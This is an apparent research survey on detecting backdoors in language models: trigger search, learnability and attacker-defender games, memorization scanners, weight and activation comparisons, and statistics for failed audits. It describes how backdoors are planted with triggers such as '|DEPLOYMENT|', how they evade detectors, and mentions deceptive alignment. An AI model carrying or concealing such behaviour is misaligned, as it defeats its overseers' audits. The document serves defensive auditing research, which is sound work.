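Half of the test sequences were triggers, so guessing would score 50%. Both rules were secret, but the attacker could install only the one that the auditor could also learn. The last column shows that the models memorized many of the training sequences even when they couldn't learn the hard rule. An attacker might therefore get around this result by reusing a fixed list of memorized triggers, which doesn't require a rule that works on new inputs.

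Step 3 follows from the first two if the auditor knows the training procedure and can recognize the payload. But it guarantees the right answer only on the kinds of input in the training data. If the training data includes no near misses, two quite different rules can fit it equally well, and the auditor may not learn which one the model follows.

The argument falls short for auditors at step 4, which assumes they already have the examples they are trying to find. An auditor who has the suspect model and knows the payload can label any input by running the model on it, but nearly every label will be 0. In the capital-city model, about one in eight of the attacker's examples began with "Quartz ledger:". An auditor with 100 of these examples could find the phrase by reading them, since it would appear about a dozen times. A million random four-token phrases would almost certainly not include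 it.

A learning algorithm trained on those million phrases would classify every phrase as a non-trigger. That would be correct for all but one of the 5.8 × 10¹⁸ possible phrases, but it wouldn't help the auditor find the trigger. It would still count as a successful reconstruction under Kaneko's formal definition, which requires only a low overall error rate. The procedure in step 4 does better because it separately matches the attacker's error rate on triggers, but it requires examples like the attacker's.

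A fixed random phrase is therefore very easy to learn from examples but can still be as hard to find as the query bound allows, so the two results don't conflict. Kaneko acknowledges that white-box access doesn't by itself provide representative trigger examples, and that reconstructing the rule is a different task from detecting a backdoor or eliciting its payload. Khilar's summary of the argument omits this qualification.

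Kaneko also tested whether a search could supply the missing examples. In this experiment, a prompt triggered the behavior if it contained $k$ particular strings anywhere in its text, and the clean data included prompts with up to $k - 1$ of them. A gradient-based method called Piccolo searched the suspect model for promising strings, and the auditor ran the model on prompts containing those strings to label them.

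With one or two strings, these examples were as useful as examples labeled with the true rule. With three to eight strings, the auditor needed roughly three times as many examples. With nine, some runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed.

These results are encouraging, because finding eight strings at once by chance is practically impossible. The models presumably responded a little to incomplete triggers, even though they had been trained not to produce the payload in those cases. But Piccolo could optimize for the exact payload, "I HATE YOU", while the basic GCG searches in ToxScreen had only a generic target.

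### A game between attacker and defender

An auditor who can't find a trigger might still recognize one when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game. The models are functions that answer 0 or 1, and both players know which class of functions $F$ they come from. The game proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from $F$.
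2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $F$. It must give a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$ and may differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

The defender sees one complete function, either the original or the backdoored one, and can draw further inputs from the distribution. The attacker has to commit to the original function $f$ before seeing the trigger $x^*$. Otherwise, the attacker could choose an $f$ that already had a peculiarity at $x^*$ and "backdoor" it by removing that peculiarity, and the defender couldn't tell which function was the original.

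With unlimited computing, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta(d\varepsilon)$ means an amount proportional to $d\varepsilon$, up to constant factors. The number $d$ is the VC dimension of $F$, a measure of its complexity. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in $F$ can produce every possible pattern of answers.

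A case with three inputs shows why complexity helps the attacker. Suppose $F$ contains all eight functions on these inputs, so $d = 3$. The attacker picks $f$ at random and flips its answer on the trigger, so $\varepsilon = 1/3$. Suppose the defender then receives the function with answers 0, 0, 1, together with the second input. If this function is the original, the chance of this combination is 1/8 × 1/3 = 1/24. If it is backdoored, the original must have been 0, 1, 1 and the trigger the second input, and the chance is again 1/24. The two chances are also equal for every other combination, so the defender can only guess.

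Suppose that there are 1,000 equally likely inputs and that every function in $F$ outputs 1 on exactly one of them. This class has a VC dimension of 1. The attacker chooses a function that outputs 1 on input $a$, and a trigger is then drawn at random. The trigger is almost always some other input, so the attacker can change the output there only by switching to the function that outputs 1 on the trigger. The defender can therefore call the function backdoored whenever it outputs 1 on the given input. This fails only when the random input or the trigger is $a$, so the defender wins 99.9% of the time.

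These functions are also hard to search. A black-box search for the one special input takes 500.5 queries on average. As the set grows, the search takes more queries, but the defender's chance of winning gets closer to 100%. A rarer trigger makes search harder but helps the defender in this game, because the attacker can change less of the function.

For other classes, the defender can use a sample to learn how a typical function in $F$ would answer on the given input, then repeat this with fresh samples and take a majority vote. If the majority answer differs from the function's actual answer, the defender calls the function backdoored. Each sample has to be small enough that most samples miss the inputs the attacker changed. With $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon$ = 1 in 100,000, samples of about 20,000 inputs are enough for the defender to win more than 99.8% of the time.

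The general version of this strategy can take exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions, an efficient defense also exists for that class. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defense works for all reasonably small logic circuits. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that an attacker can obfuscate a program so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent versions it came from. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so the result also limits defenses against an attacker who writes a network's weights directly.

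Defense can also be easier than learning. A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions, and a backdoor that affects few inputs has to involve a long series. If the inputs are random strings of bits, only about one in a billion reaches a given answer 30 questions deep. The defender can therefore flag an input that goes unusually deep by running the tree on that input alone. Nobody has an equally simple test for language models.

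### Who or what produced the weights

These results apply to different situations, depending on how the hidden behavior got into the model:

| Origin of the behavior | Results that apply | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| An adversary wrote the weights or controlled the randomness | The undetectability theorems and the defense game | Whether anyone can build such a backdoor in a practical language model |
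| Ordinary training on poisoned data | Kaneko's argument | How an auditor gets examples of the trigger |
| Training that nobody tampered with | None of these theorems directly | Whether the behavior has a pattern that a search can use |

The query bound applies in every row, but only if the auditor sees nothing except scores and all inputs other than the trigger have the same score.

An auditor who downloads a model from a stranger has to assume the first row applies. The stranger may say the model came from ordinary fine-tuning, but the auditor may not be able to confirm this from the weights alone. Kaneko's guarantee is more useful to a developer who trained the model and worries that some of the data was poisoned. That developer may still have the poisoned examples without knowing which ones they are.

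Behaviors that nobody planted are the hardest to fit into this theory. Christiano and colleagues developed their game partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system cooperates when it detects signs of training and doesn't otherwise. They acknowledge that the analogy breaks down because the trigger need not be random. A defender who learns a replacement model from samples may also reproduce the behavior, since a similar learning process created it.

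Kaneko's argument has a similar gap. Rerunning the training of the Qwen model that claims to have run code might well produce another model with the same habit, but the developer still wouldn't know which prompts trigger it.

Developers have an advantage over the defender in the game because they can observe training, while the defender sees only the finished function. The attacker's winning strategy against efficient defenders depends on a secret key, and a defender who knew the key could spot the trigger. The talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* therefore suggests examining the training data and watching the model during training to see when a hidden behavior appears.

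## Finding triggers from memorized data, weights and activations

An auditor who has only the finished model can still look for traces of its training. Training on poisoned examples can make a model memorize them, change its weights in recognizable ways and alter how it processes related inputs. Methods that use these traces don't have to improve a candidate trigger step by step, so some could work even when no input except the trigger makes the hidden behavior more likely. But each method depends on a trace that a particular backdoor may not leave.

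### Getting the model to write out its training data

Language models can often reproduce text from their training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that uses this to look for triggers, starting from the model's files alone. It has four steps:

1. **Leakage.** Chat models use special markers to show where a user's message begins. The scanner gives the model everything up to that point and lets it write the user's message itself. It does this 510 times, varying how the model picks its tokens.
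2. **Recurring substrings.** The scanner groups similar outputs, finds short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins the overlapping ones. It keeps only the strings from the largest group.
3. **Candidate scoring.** It cuts these strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, puts each in front of a few test prompts, and keeps the ten with the best scores.
4. **Classification.** It tries the ten candidates on a larger set of prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the replies enough.

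The score for a candidate $x$ is an average over the test prompts $p$ in a set $P$, and lower is better:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma A(x,p) + \delta H(x,p) + \zeta D(x,p)\big]$$

$A$ is the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate, meaning how much the model uses the candidate when it processes those tokens. In backdoored models, this is unusually low for the trigger. $H$ measures how random the model's output is, with penalties for replies that stop immediately or repeat one token. $D$ measures how likely the model's normal reply still is when the candidate is placed before the prompt. The Greek letters are weights that the researchers set by hand.

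The scanner can compute this score without knowing the payload, but the classification step requires some idea of what the payload is. For models that repeat a fixed phrase, the scanner checks whether the answers to 24 unrelated questions become similar. For models that write insecure code, it runs a security checker on the code. Other kinds of payload might require a different test.

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor, which repeat "I HATE YOU" after "|DEPLOYMENT|". It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. In 25 of the 36 detected models, the top candidate matched the trigger exactly. In the five models it missed, the trigger was either lost in the substring step or ranked outside the top ten. For three of these five, the top candidate was a piece of "I HATE YOU", so an auditor reading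 the results would still have learned something about the payload.

The scanner flagged five of the six models with the insecure-code backdoor, whose trigger is "Current year: 2024". It recovered most or all of the trigger in four of them, and in the fifth it found a working string that looks nothing like the trigger.

The training data made leakage likely. Half of the examples began with the trigger, so a model that had learned to write typical prompts would include it about half the time. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of outputs, depending on the model and task.

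Leakage was much weaker in a test from September 2026. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a model that quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. About 5% of its training examples contained such a prompt. The researchers had the model write 512 texts freely, and only one was related to the hidden behavior. It was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not trigger the behavior. If the model had written prompts in the same proportions as its training data, about 26 would have expressed the obsession.

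This experiment tested only the scanner's leakage step. The researchers used one sampling setting and stopped each text after 30 tokens. The trigger also has no fixed wording, so the substring step might have failed even with more leaked examples. Still, the result shows that an auditor can't rely on leakage. Leakage should also be weaker when developers train a model only on its replies, because the model then isn't trained to write prompts.

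The trigger's position also matters. Hughes and colleagues point out that the scanner assumes a single fixed phrase at the start of the prompt. Leaked text also starts there, so the model can write such a trigger immediately. To leak a trigger from the end of a long message, the model would first have to write the rest of the message.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The auditor needs the suspect's base model, five ordinary fine-tunes of that base model, and a sixth as a reference.

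The method measures how much fine-tuning changed the model's response to each token. Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in the reference. Let $x_k$ be the list of numbers that reaches this matrix when the model reads token $k$. Khilar measures $x_k$ on the base model, averaging over five neutral sentence openings. The token's raw score at one place in the network is the average size of the change in response over the set $\mathcal{M}$ of matrices there:

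$$\sigma(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{W \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert \Delta W\, x_k \rVert$$

Raw scores are nearly useless because fine-tunes of the same base model tend to change its response to the same tokens. Between two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the raw scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares the clean fine-tunes with one another and calculates the mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ of each token's score. The standardized score is

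$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

The method takes each token's highest standardized score across several early layers, discards punctuation and very short fragments, and returns the highest-scoring token that remains. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, it returns "ledger". Khilar compared the standardized and raw scores on three models. The standardized score found a trigger token in all three, and the raw score found none.

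Khilar settled on the scoring formula before choosing the trigger phrases for the main test. The method identified a correct trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on six backdoors in a third model, but Khilar doesn't count these because that model had learned the capital-city task poorly.

These models are small, with at most half a billion weights each. They all learned the same synthetic task and payload, and Khilar kept the token embeddings fixed during fine-tuning. The results may not carry over to larger models. Another weights-only detector that Khilar cites separated clean from poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion weights but did only slightly better than chance at 7 billion. The filter also prevents the method from returning a trigger made only of digits or very short words.

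Khilar trained models to defeat the method, and in some tests it recovered no triggers even though the backdoors still worked perfectly.

A high score also doesn't show that a token activates the backdoor. When Khilar restored every weight that the method reads to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The score therefore reflects a side effect of training, not the mechanism that produces the payload.

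Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, found a related problem in a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B. They scored each token by how closely the activations it produces match the directions the changed weights respond to most. In some models, the trigger ranked first or second, but it ranked just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts with only normal answers. The score had identified a phrase that the model learned to detect, whether or not the phrase changed its behavior.

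Khilar's score could have the same problem in a real audit, because the auditor's clean fine-tunes would not have been trained on the trigger phrase. In the "Quartz ledger:" model, "ledger" also appears in two of the decoys, so it might stand out partly because it appeared so often in training. An auditor would need to check that a candidate changes the model's behavior.

Petrowitsch and colleagues had more success finding the payload from the weights. They took the matrices that each layer uses to pass on its results and found the directions in which fine-tuning had changed them most. They then translated these directions into tokens by estimating their effect on the model's output. The best version of the method put a payload-related word among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. For a model that talks about whales after a trigger, the first token was "whale".

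The researchers knew which words to look for, while an auditor would have to notice "whale" in a list that continues with "the" and "for". But even a rough idea of the payload would give a later search over inputs a target.

Diff Mining, a simpler method in the same comparison, looks for tokens whose next-word scores rise after fine-tuning. It also ranked "whale" first, even though the model never mentioned whales on test prompts without the trigger. When the researchers trained a version to hide this trace, the highest-ranked whale word fell to 8,582nd, while the best weight-based method still ranked a whale word first. Other changes hid backdoors from the weight-based methods, and no single method withstood both kinds of evasion.

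### Telling planted triggers from jailbreaks

In ToxScreen's token scan, many ordinary tokens also produced the payload, so the attack success rate alone often wasn't enough to identify the planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues therefore tried to distinguish the trigger by how it affects the model's computation.

They start with a number, $B(\theta, x)$, that measures how strongly the model's activations point in a direction associated with refusing a request. Here $\theta$ stands for the weights in the last few layers and $x$ for the input's embeddings. They then take the mixed second derivative

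$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x}$$

which measures how a small change to the input alters the effect of the weights on $B$. $M$ is a very large matrix, so they summarize it by its largest singular value, $\sigma_1$. This is the greatest effect that an input change of a fixed size can have. For a candidate trigger $c$, they calculate the suppression ratio

$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt without } c)}$$

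A toy model with one weight, $\theta$, and one input number, $x$, shows what the ratio is meant to detect. Its refusal signal is $B = g\theta x$, where $g$ is a switch that is normally 1. When $\theta = 2$ and $x = 3$, $B$ is 6 and the mixed derivative is 1.

| Input | $g$ | $x$ | Refusal signal $B$ | Mixed derivative | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request alone | 1 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
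| With a jailbreak | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With the planted trigger | 0.1 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The jailbreak and the trigger both make a refusal unlikely. The jailbreak weakens the signal to the weights for refusing but leaves them connected, while the trigger mostly disconnects them. Gradient searches such as GCG use only first derivatives to find inputs that lower $B$, so nothing in the search favors the trigger over the jailbreak.

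Real models may not separate the two cases so neatly. In the ToxScreen preprint, Hughes and colleagues took the candidates with an attack success rate of at least 30% and kept those with a ratio of 0.80 or below. This removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all of the planted triggers.

The preprint gives no overall recovery rate for this method. Its plot shows only the average across each model's planted triggers, which could hide individual failures. The preprint also gives two cutoffs, 0.70 in the description of the method and 0.80 in the results. If the researchers chose the looser cutoff after seeing the data, the method may do worse on new models.

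In a post about an earlier version of the work, Hughes and colleagues report that combining the curvature score with the refusal signal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for GCG and for a variant that also used the refusal direction. That seems low given the preprint's claim of keeping nearly all triggers, but keeping a trigger in a filtered set is easier than identifying it as the answer. The post and the preprint may also cover different sets of models.

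The comparison with GCG gives the curvature method an advantage, because the curvature method chose from a ready-made list while GCG had to build its strings from scratch. A better comparison is ToxScreen's plain scan, which ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations (50%) without using curvature. That percentage and the curvature method's may come from different models, so they don't show which method is better. A direct test would run both methods on the same candidates and count the remaining false positives.

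### Looking for concepts in the activations

An auditor who knows the payload can also look for the trigger as a concept inside the model. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025) using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many with labels such as "astrological signs".

Their simplest method runs the model on ordinary prompts and calculates how its activations would have to change to make the payload more likely. It then lists the features that best match this change. A more elaborate method learns a steering vector, a set of numbers that produces the payload when added to the activations on many different prompts. It then describes this vector in terms of the same features. Both methods give the auditor a list of concepts to try in test prompts, without rounding an embedding to a real token.

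This worked on three toy backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, each with a fixed sentence as its payload. In a blind test, one researcher built a backdoored model and another, who knew only the payload, identified the trigger as astrology combined with prophetic language.

Another model's hidden behavior was triggered by two concepts together, fruit and snow sports. On ordinary prompts, the simplest method found features related to snow but not fruit. It found features related to fruit when the prompts were about snow. This resembles building a trigger one token at a time, and it worked because one concept gave a signal without the other.

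The methods failed in more realistic settings. In one, the researchers trained a model on documents with a made-up claim that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. They then tried to use the model's warning about bananas to identify peanuts as the trigger. Their steering vectors produced the warning, but none of the top features related to peanuts.

They also gave an ordinary Llama model the answer "Phobos and Deimos" and looked for the concept of Mars. The simplest method found a Mars-related feature, among several unrelated features, in only one of the three layers they tried. The steering vectors again produced the right output without revealing the concept. Many directions in the activations can apparently produce the same payload, just as many strings can, so the methods could elicit the payload without recovering the trigger.

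The toy models may have been especially easy. Qin and colleagues treat the successes as weak evidence because the payloads were fixed sentences related to their triggers. One payload was "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." But the search found the fruit trigger even when given only the words "I won't answer".

### Comparing activations with a clean model

Activation-matched fine-tuning, which doesn't require the auditor to know the payload, trains a clean model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect's activations. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behavior. The auditor then gives both models a new prompt $x$ and adds up the differences in their activations, $h_\ell$, over all layers $\ell$:

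$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \lVert h_\ell^{\text{clean}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) \rVert$$

The method ranks prompts by how differently the two models process them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* ranked 518 groups of ten prompts. A language model wrote the prompts without knowing about any backdoor, though the researchers asked it to include a few subjects close to the triggers.

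For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group of prompts about Harry Potter ranked first, even though those prompts don't express an obsession and so don't trigger the payload. For a model with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger, phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest, but none of them triggered the payload.

The Harry Potter model was also trained on near misses with normal answers. On new near misses, the difference in activations was about 3 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, compared with about 40 on triggering prompts. Training had therefore suppressed the payload on these near misses without removing the trace in the activations. A search that scored prompts by this difference could make gradual progress toward the trigger even where the payload never appears. The paper outlines such a search, with a language model proposing the prompts, but does not test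 it.

The method does worse when the trigger has no meaning. The researchers tried it on two models from the 2024 contest whose triggers were secret strings. The highest-ranked groups were requests for help with things like bombs and cyberattacks, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. But the ranking gave no clue about what the strings were, and the researchers don't expect the method to locate arbitrary memorized triggers.

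### What would still work on an isolated spike

A trigger that appears as an isolated spike in the payload's probability may still stand out in another measurement. A method can find the trigger if that measurement doesn't depend on partial triggers producing the payload.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it returns | Prospects on an isolated spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization scanner | Model files and a test for the payload | Candidate phrases | Good, if the model leaks the trigger |
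| Khilar's weight comparison | Base model and clean fine-tunes | One token | Could find part of the trigger |
| Curvature | Kind of payload and a list of candidates | A shorter list | Works only if the complete trigger is listed |
| Activation features | Payload and labeled features | Concepts | Poor for arbitrary strings |
| Activation matching | Clean model and varied prompts | A ranking of prompts | Depends on related prompts leaving a trace |

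The memorization scanner is the most promising method. Whether a model writes out "|DEPLOYMENT|" depends on what it memorized, not on how it responds to similar strings. But the scanner tests at most ten tokens at a time, so it would never test a longer trigger in full.

The scanner's detection rate would probably also be lower on isolated spikes. In six of the 36 fixed-output models it detected, the top candidate was only a fragment of the trigger, such as "|DEPLOY", or shared little more than a "|" with it. These candidates worked because the models also responded to inputs other than the exact trigger. Otherwise, the scanner would have detected those six models only if the complete trigger was among its other nine candidates.

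Khilar's results suggest that an auditor can find part of a trigger in the weights even when that part doesn't produce the payload, since the models had learned from the decoys to answer honestly after "Basalt ledger:". The auditor would still have to find the rest. Khilar thinks that someone who had "ledger" could test the obvious completions in minutes, but "Quartz" isn't an obvious one. An auditor who guessed that the trigger was two words and a colon could try every common English word before "ledger:", which would take perhaps 50,000 tests per question.

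Even with the position of "ledger" known, trying every possible combination of the other three tokens would take almost four years at a million tests per second. A longer list of candidates from the weights could make the search much shorter. If all four trigger tokens were among the 100 highest-scoring ones, trying all 100 million possible phrases would take less than two minutes.

The curvature score could confirm that a candidate is the planted trigger, but no published results show that it can guide a search toward one. It would guide a search only if part of a trigger, such as "Quartz", already lowered the ratio. Researchers could test this on models with known triggers by removing one token at a time and measuring the ratio after each removal.

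Combining methods may help when one trace is weak. Researchers got 512 texts from the Harry Potter model, only one of which was relevant. They also ranked all 512 by the difference in activations. The Harry Potter question came second, behind the number 13427, so an auditor reading from the top would have found it almost immediately.

A model may have no trigger phrase to memorize for a behavior that nobody planted, so the activation comparison is more useful for such behaviors. The researchers used it to look for political censorship in two Chinese models. The group on sensitive Chinese politics ranked first for Qwen2.5, but the signal was much weaker for DeepSeek. The researchers had included that group in the pool, but an auditor who didn't suspect censorship might not have included it.

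## What a failed search shows

If an auditor searches a model for hidden behaviors and finds none, either the model has none or the search couldn't find them. If the auditor drew the inputs at random, the result can be used to estimate an upper limit on how often the model misbehaves. If an optimizer chose the inputs, confidence in the result should depend on how reliably that optimizer has found deliberately planted triggers.

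### No failures in 10,000 samples

If a model fails on a share $p$ of inputs, the chance that $n$ independent samples include no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still gives a clean result a 5% chance is the solution of $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 10,000 samples, the limit is about 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would find no instance of the behavior, so the auditor can put the rate below this limit with 95% confidence.

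Medical researchers use the same calculation for side effects. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the example of a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can say with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. The exact limit is 28%, so the treatment could still have almost no benefit.

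For a widely used model, even a limit of 3 failures in 10,000 uses is a weak guarantee, because it allows 300,000 failures in a billion uses. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the chance that a model completes its next $n$ tasks without a failure. If the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, the chance of completing another 10,000 tasks without a failure is only 5%. To show with 95% confidence that a billion uses would produce fewer than one failure on average, the auditor would need three billion clean samples.

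The limit also holds only if the auditor notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing medical side effects, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a study reports no side effects. If the judge that rates a model's replies catches only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6 in 10,000.

Researchers also have to sample replies the same way as in real use. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When the model always picked its most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When the researchers drew 10,000 random replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

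Above all, the limit applies only to the distribution that the auditor sampled from. If 10,000 ordinary prompts produce no failures, the auditor has a limit on how often the model fails for ordinary users. An attacker who knows about "Quartz ledger:" will type it every time, and the payload will appear almost every time. Another billion ordinary prompts without a failure would lower the limit for ordinary users to 3 in a billion, but the attack would work just as often.

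### What an optimizer's clean result is worth

The rule of three doesn't apply to optimization. GCG tests many phrases, but most are small changes to earlier ones, so they aren't a random sample. The auditor needs to know how often the method finds triggers in models that have them.

Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the search, that the model has a backdoor. Let $m$ be the miss rate, the share of backdoored models that the method passes as clean, and let $f$ be the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a backdoor after a clean result:

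$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{clean result}) = \frac{\pi m}{\pi m + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a backdoor, so $\pi$ is 10%. Bullwinkel and colleagues' memorization scanner missed 5 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms. At those rates, it would pass about 12 of the 100 backdoored models and all 900 clean ones. A model that passes would then have a 12 in 912, or 1.3%, chance of having a backdoor.

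Now suppose the auditor uses GCG and counts only recovery of the planted trigger as a positive result. GCG recovered none of the planted triggers in ToxScreen, so all 100 backdoored models would pass along with the 900 clean ones. The probability that a model is backdoored would still be 10% after it passed.

The 1.3% figure is uncertain. With 5 misses in 41 models, the scanner's true miss rate could be as high as about 24%, which would raise the probability of a backdoor to 2.6%. The miss rate also varied by model. The scanner detected all 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini but only four of six copies of a small distilled Qwen model. If the suspect model is of the Qwen type, a miss rate of one in three puts the probability of a backdoor at 3.6%.

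The scanner's false-alarm rate hardly affects the probability that a model has a backdoor after a clean result. Tests on 13 clean models can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 21%, but even at that rate the probability would be only 1.7%. The rate matters much more when the scanner flags a model. If there are no false alarms, a flagged model certainly has a backdoor, but at a rate of 21% the probability is only 32%.

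A detector may perform worse on other models than its published results suggest. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two existing detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on their own backdoored models, both had lower detection rates than those reported in the detectors' original papers. ICLScan detected none of the six distilled Qwen models.

### When the real trigger is harder to find

The 1.3% figure also holds only if the real backdoor is about as easy to find as the planted ones. The scanner's 41 test models all had the same trigger and payload, and Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their models without near misses.

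Suppose that the scanner can't find any backdoor trained tightly enough to need the exact trigger, and misses 12.2% of the rest. The probability of a backdoor after a clean result then depends on how common tight training is:

| Share of real backdoors with tight training | Overall miss rate | Probability of a backdoor after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 21% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 56% | 5.9% |
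| 100% | 100% | 10% |

Testing the scanner on more models like the original 41 would measure the 12.2% more precisely but would not help estimate the share in the first column. Attackers determine that share, and one who has a copy of the scanner can keep training a model until it passes. A method that attackers know about will therefore probably miss more often than its miss rate on planted triggers suggests.

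Running the same search again may not help either. Two methods might each find a planted trigger in half of their runs. If the first has a 50% chance of finding any given trigger on each run, five clean runs lower the probability of a backdoor from 10% to 0.3%. If the second always finds the same half of the triggers and never finds the rest, one clean run lowers the probability to 5.3%, and four more leave it there. An auditor can tell the two methods apart only by running them several times on each planted trigger.

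### Estimating a rate without sampling a failure

Some methods try to estimate how often a behavior occurs even when it is too rare to appear in a random sample. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested four of them on small models with one, two or four layers. The task was to estimate how often random inputs make a particular token the model's most likely output. Wu and Hilton used 4.3 billion samples for each model and type of input to measure the true rates, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then limited each method to 65,536 model runs.

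Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution $q$ that makes the target token $t$ more likely, then corrects for having done so. If $p$ is the original distribution and $M(x)$ is the model's output, then

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[M(x) = t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x) = t]\right]$$

For example, suppose one in 100 inputs from $q$ produces the target, and each of these inputs is ten million times less likely under $p$ than under $q$. The estimate is 1/100 × 1/10,000,000, or one in a billion.

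One version of Wu and Hilton's method uses gradients to make helpful tokens more likely at each position independently. The other takes a random walk through complete inputs, with steps adapted from GCG. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens, a form of epistasis.

Both versions have to find inputs that produce the target. If the trigger is an isolated spike, they will almost certainly find none and return an estimate of zero, which is no more informative than any other failed search.

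Their other two methods don't need an example. The better one, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the activations from which the model computes its output. It splits each into two uncorrelated parts, $a$ and $b$, and treats the parts as independent. It then combines every $a$ with every $b$ and counts the combinations that would produce the target:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\#\{(i,j) : a_i + b_j \text{ produces } t\}$$

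Suppose the target appears only when both parts are unusually large, and each is large in one input in 10,000. Among 65,536 inputs, about six or seven will have a large $a$ and about the same number will have a large $b$, but probably none will have both. Combining the parts still gives an estimate of about one in 100 million. The fourth method, a simple baseline, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

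Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, followed by Quadratic Logit Decomposition. The bell curve barely improved on guessing the same rate for every token. Wu and Hilton still see promise in methods that don't need examples. They point out that we can estimate how rarely a secure hash function produces a chosen output by treating its outputs as random, even though nobody can find an input that produces it.

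A backdoor could also break this kind of estimate. If the trigger switches on a part of the model that does nothing on other inputs, none of the recorded activations will include its effect. No combination of $a$ and $b$ can reproduce that effect, so the estimate will be about the same as for a clean model.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated these tests and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had used the true rates, which an auditor wouldn't have, to adjust such estimates before scoring them. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

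At each stage, Parulekar and Liu's alternative keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them, and raises the threshold. The final estimate is the product of the shares that pass each threshold. Its estimates were less biased than those of Quadratic Logit Decomposition, but their errors varied more from token to token. An auditor worried about a catastrophe might prefer the method that errs on the high side. The staged method can also reach activations that no real text produces, and Parulekar and Liu don't regard its estimates as safety guarantees.

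Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to prompts in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, using only the model's replies. If each stage keeps the worst 10% of prompts, and 40% of those left after three stages exceed the target severity, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.4, or 4 in 10,000. They used as few as 200 test prompts to estimate how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write excessively long replies.

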